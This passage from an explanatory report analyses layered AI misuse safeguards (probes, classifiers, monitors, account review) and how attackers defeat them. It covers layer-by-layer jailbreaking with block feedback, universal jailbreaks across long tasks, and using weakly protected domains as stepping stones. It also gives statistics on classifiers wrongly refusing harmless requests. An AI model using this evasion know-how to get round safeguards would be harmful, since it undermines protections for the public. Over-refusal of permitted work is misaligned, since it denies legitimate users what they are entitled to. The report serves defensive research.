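The final system gains some protection from combining two different detectors. When its first stage, a linear probe, flags an exchange, a separate classifier scores the text, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The system can therefore still block an attack that one detector scores too low if the other scores it high enough.

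Cunningham and colleagues tested this idea on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set each detector and each combination to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, so a combination couldn't do better just by blocking more. The probe and a small classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of ordinary classifiers that cost more to run. The probe's and small classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two ordinary classifiers.

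This is probably the clearest evidence that adding a different kind of layer helps more than adding another of the same kind, but the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test set itself. That inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. The researchers also used old attacks that weren't written to fool a probe. Anthropic expects a model's activations to be harder to manipulate than its output, but testing this requires adaptive attacks.

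### The layers around GPT-5.6

OpenAI protects the GPT-5.6 models with more kinds of layer. On the two larger models, Sol and Terra, activation classifiers look for signs of harmful content in high-risk areas. If they detect any, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. The two-stage monitor described earlier covers both of these models and the smallest one, Luna. On Sol and Terra, either of two kinds of topic classifier can send a conversation to the monitor's reasoning model, which makes it harder for an attack to get past the first stage. Automated and sometimes human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse across an account's activity.

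OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers and account monitoring "to decorrelate our safeguards". This should help if the layers would otherwise learn the same mistakes from the same examples, but it can't correct a gap in a policy that all the layers follow. A developer could measure how much the layers' failures still overlap by running the same attacks with each layer switched off in turn.

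OpenAI's published figures for the monitor allow a rough estimate of the overlap between its two checks, one on the prompt and one on the reply. For a set of difficult test cases, OpenAI reports how many the monitor caught from the prompt, from the reply, and overall. The overall figures are higher than either of the others, so they presumably count a case as caught if at least one check flagged it. If so, each check missed the following share of cases:

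| Domain | Prompt check missed | Reply check missed | Both missed | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

In biology, the reply check missed about 42% of the cases that the prompt check had missed. In cybersecurity, it missed about 77%, and using both checks lowered the miss rate by less than one percentage point compared with the reply check alone. Some overlap is expected because both checks belong to the same monitor and the test set contains many borderline cases that are hard for any check. The figures don't measure the overlap between the monitor and the trained refusals, which OpenAI tried to reduce. They do show that two checks can give much less protection than multiplying their separate error rates would predict.

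The testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who broke GPT-5.6 in every round saw how the classifiers labeled each attempt. This made them much more like the attacker who needs 2,000 attempts than the one who needs a million.

#### Whether long tasks multiply the cost

OpenAI also expects the length of a cyberattack to help the defender. Serious attacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially and the model performs the task less well.

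The argument holds if a single failure ruins the whole task. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of exchanges, and the task needs 100 of them. The chance of completing it without a failure is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.003\%$$

so the attacker would need about 38,000 runs. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model for scientific work. Their best red-teamer got detailed answers to six questions in ten, which would give that person about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a process.

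But if the attacker can retry a failed step without losing earlier progress, 100 steps take only about 111 attempts. The number of attempts then rises in proportion to the length of the task, as it does for an attacker who solves one layer at a time. Bans and account reviews make OpenAI's claim more plausible because they can force an attacker to start again.

A universal jailbreak removes most of this effort because it works at every step. OpenAI accepts this and therefore concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. Some of AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 worked throughout long tasks, so until OpenAI fixed them, the length of a task did not protect against them.

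### FAR.AI's advice to defenders

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system that stopped every conventional attack on a set of weapons questions, but usually failed on the same questions against an attack designed for layered defences. The researchers, from FAR.AI and AISI, used open-weight models to build the system, which had an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter.

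Some conditions favoured the attackers. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, and the models were probably much smaller than the ones companies use. But the researchers also helped the defenders by letting the filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most users would accept. The study is therefore better evidence of how layered systems fail than of how soon a commercial one would fail.

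McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers hide which component blocked a request, by making every refusal look the same and take the same time. In the example with two filters, this could raise the number of attempts needed from 2,000 to a million. Hiding it completely is hard in a chat service that shows text as the model writes it, because a reply that stops halfway tells the user that the request got past the input filter. Secrecy also isn't enough on its own, since the researchers had some success against a system that gave them no feedback, after developing their attack on a similar one.

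For the same reason, they advise developers to keep their filter models strictly separate from the models they release to the public. Attackers who have a copy of a filter can study it on their own computers, where the developer can't log their attempts or ban them.

Their third recommendation is to test layered systems with attacks designed to get past several layers. Their own pipeline had looked almost unbreakable on the weapons questions when tested with conventional attacks, and a developer who stopped testing there would have wrongly concluded that the layers worked.

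### What explains the fortyfold gain

Added layers may be only one reason for the fortyfold rise in expert effort that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured between two systems. AISI links progress of this kind to companies adding layers, such as Anthropic's classifiers, but also to better refusal training and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. The older system was broken with an attack that was already public, so blocking that attack alone might have made the system much harder to evade.

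The comparison doesn't separate these causes. AISI names neither system, so the two may also have differed in ways it doesn't describe. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strength of the best safeguards it tested to more than a year of investment in layered defences, but a company that invests in layers for that long probably improves its training and monitoring too.

Sharma and colleagues' test of separate components is the better guide, because the attacks stayed the same while the safeguards changed. Attempts per success rose from about 7 to 200, but the attacks did not adapt. To measure the effect on time directly, researchers would give matched groups of experts the same model, with and without its classifiers, and record how long each group took to find a jailbreak. Most groups would need to be large, because that time depends so much on luck and skill.

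### Domains with only one working layer

AISI notes that some layers cover only one type of harm, which leaves other requests with fewer safeguards. A developer might train a classifier on biological weapons and rely on trained refusals for everything else. A request about fraud would then meet only one of the product's two layers. In Davies's comparison, one model took five hours to jailbreak for biology and ten minutes for other harms. That fits this pattern, although the model's training may also have been stronger for biology.

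A similar problem occurs in combination therapy when only one drug reaches some part of the body. In the model by Moreno-Gamez and colleagues, pathogens that become resistant to that drug there need only one more change to survive where both drugs are present.

Attackers could use a thinly protected domain in the same way. Someone who wants forbidden biology answers could learn to get past the trained refusals on a subject that has no classifier, and would then have only the classifier left to get past. That would bring the attacker closer to the 2,000-attempt case even if the developer hid which layer blocked each request. AISI's figures show that less protected domains fail sooner, but not that attackers use them to prepare for attacks on better protected ones. A method that gets past refusals about fraud may also not work on refusals about pathogens, which developers train more heavily.

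The comparison is also weaker because doctors can do little about tissues that a drug barely enters, whereas a developer can extend a classifier to a new domain by writing new rules and training on new examples. Sharma and colleagues did this when they moved from a broad policy on weapons to one on chemical weapons. Deciding what to block is often the difficult part. AISI expects harms to be easier to defend against when few innocent requests resemble them, which may be one reason some products have more layers for biology than for cybersecurity.

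### What the extra layers cost

The 2025 classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A developer can reduce this cost by using the expensive classifier only when necessary. In Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and screened everything, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one. Compared with running the larger classifier on all traffic, the cost was

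$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 43\%$$

A probe needs almost no computing, so in the final system nearly all the added computing came from the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passed on. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. With an increase that small, the extra computing is no longer a strong reason for a large developer to rely on refusal training alone.

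Layers can also delay replies. If an output classifier had to read a whole reply before the user saw any of it, users would wait much longer for long answers. Anthropic's classifiers avoid most of this delay by scoring the text as the model writes it, and OpenAI's system pauses only when it detects a possible problem. Hiding which layer blocked a request also adds delay. If the input filter refuses in a fifth of a second and the output filter after five seconds, the developer has to hold back the quick refusals for almost five seconds to make them look the same.

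Blocking legitimate use is usually the more serious drawback, because each layer can add its own mistakes. If two layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% when they make the same mistakes and almost 2% when their mistakes are independent. Independence makes the layers more effective against attackers, but it also frustrates more legitimate users. Developers can compensate by making each layer less strict, but this gives up some of the protection.

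Anthropic has greatly reduced these mistakes since the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. An improved version with the same broad policy refused about 1.74%, and the chemical-weapons version added 0.38 percentage points to the normal refusal rate. Anthropic reports 0.05% for the 2026 system and calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38 figure, but that figure came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

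When attacks are rare, even a low rate of wrongful blocking can affect many harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is a real attack, a system that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests stops about 50 of them for each attack. Some users are also wrongly blocked more often than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' mistakes were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would encounter them more often than the average user. In cybersecurity, Anthropic blocks a large fraction of the requests to Claude Fable 5 that it considers low-risk. These can include requests to look for flaws that other tools already find.

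OpenAI deals with part of this problem by giving vetted biologists and security professionals a less restrictive version of its safeguards. It still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. For these users, more of the protection depends on the identity check, because an attacker who takes over an approved account faces fewer restrictions than an ordinary user. OpenAI therefore requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models.
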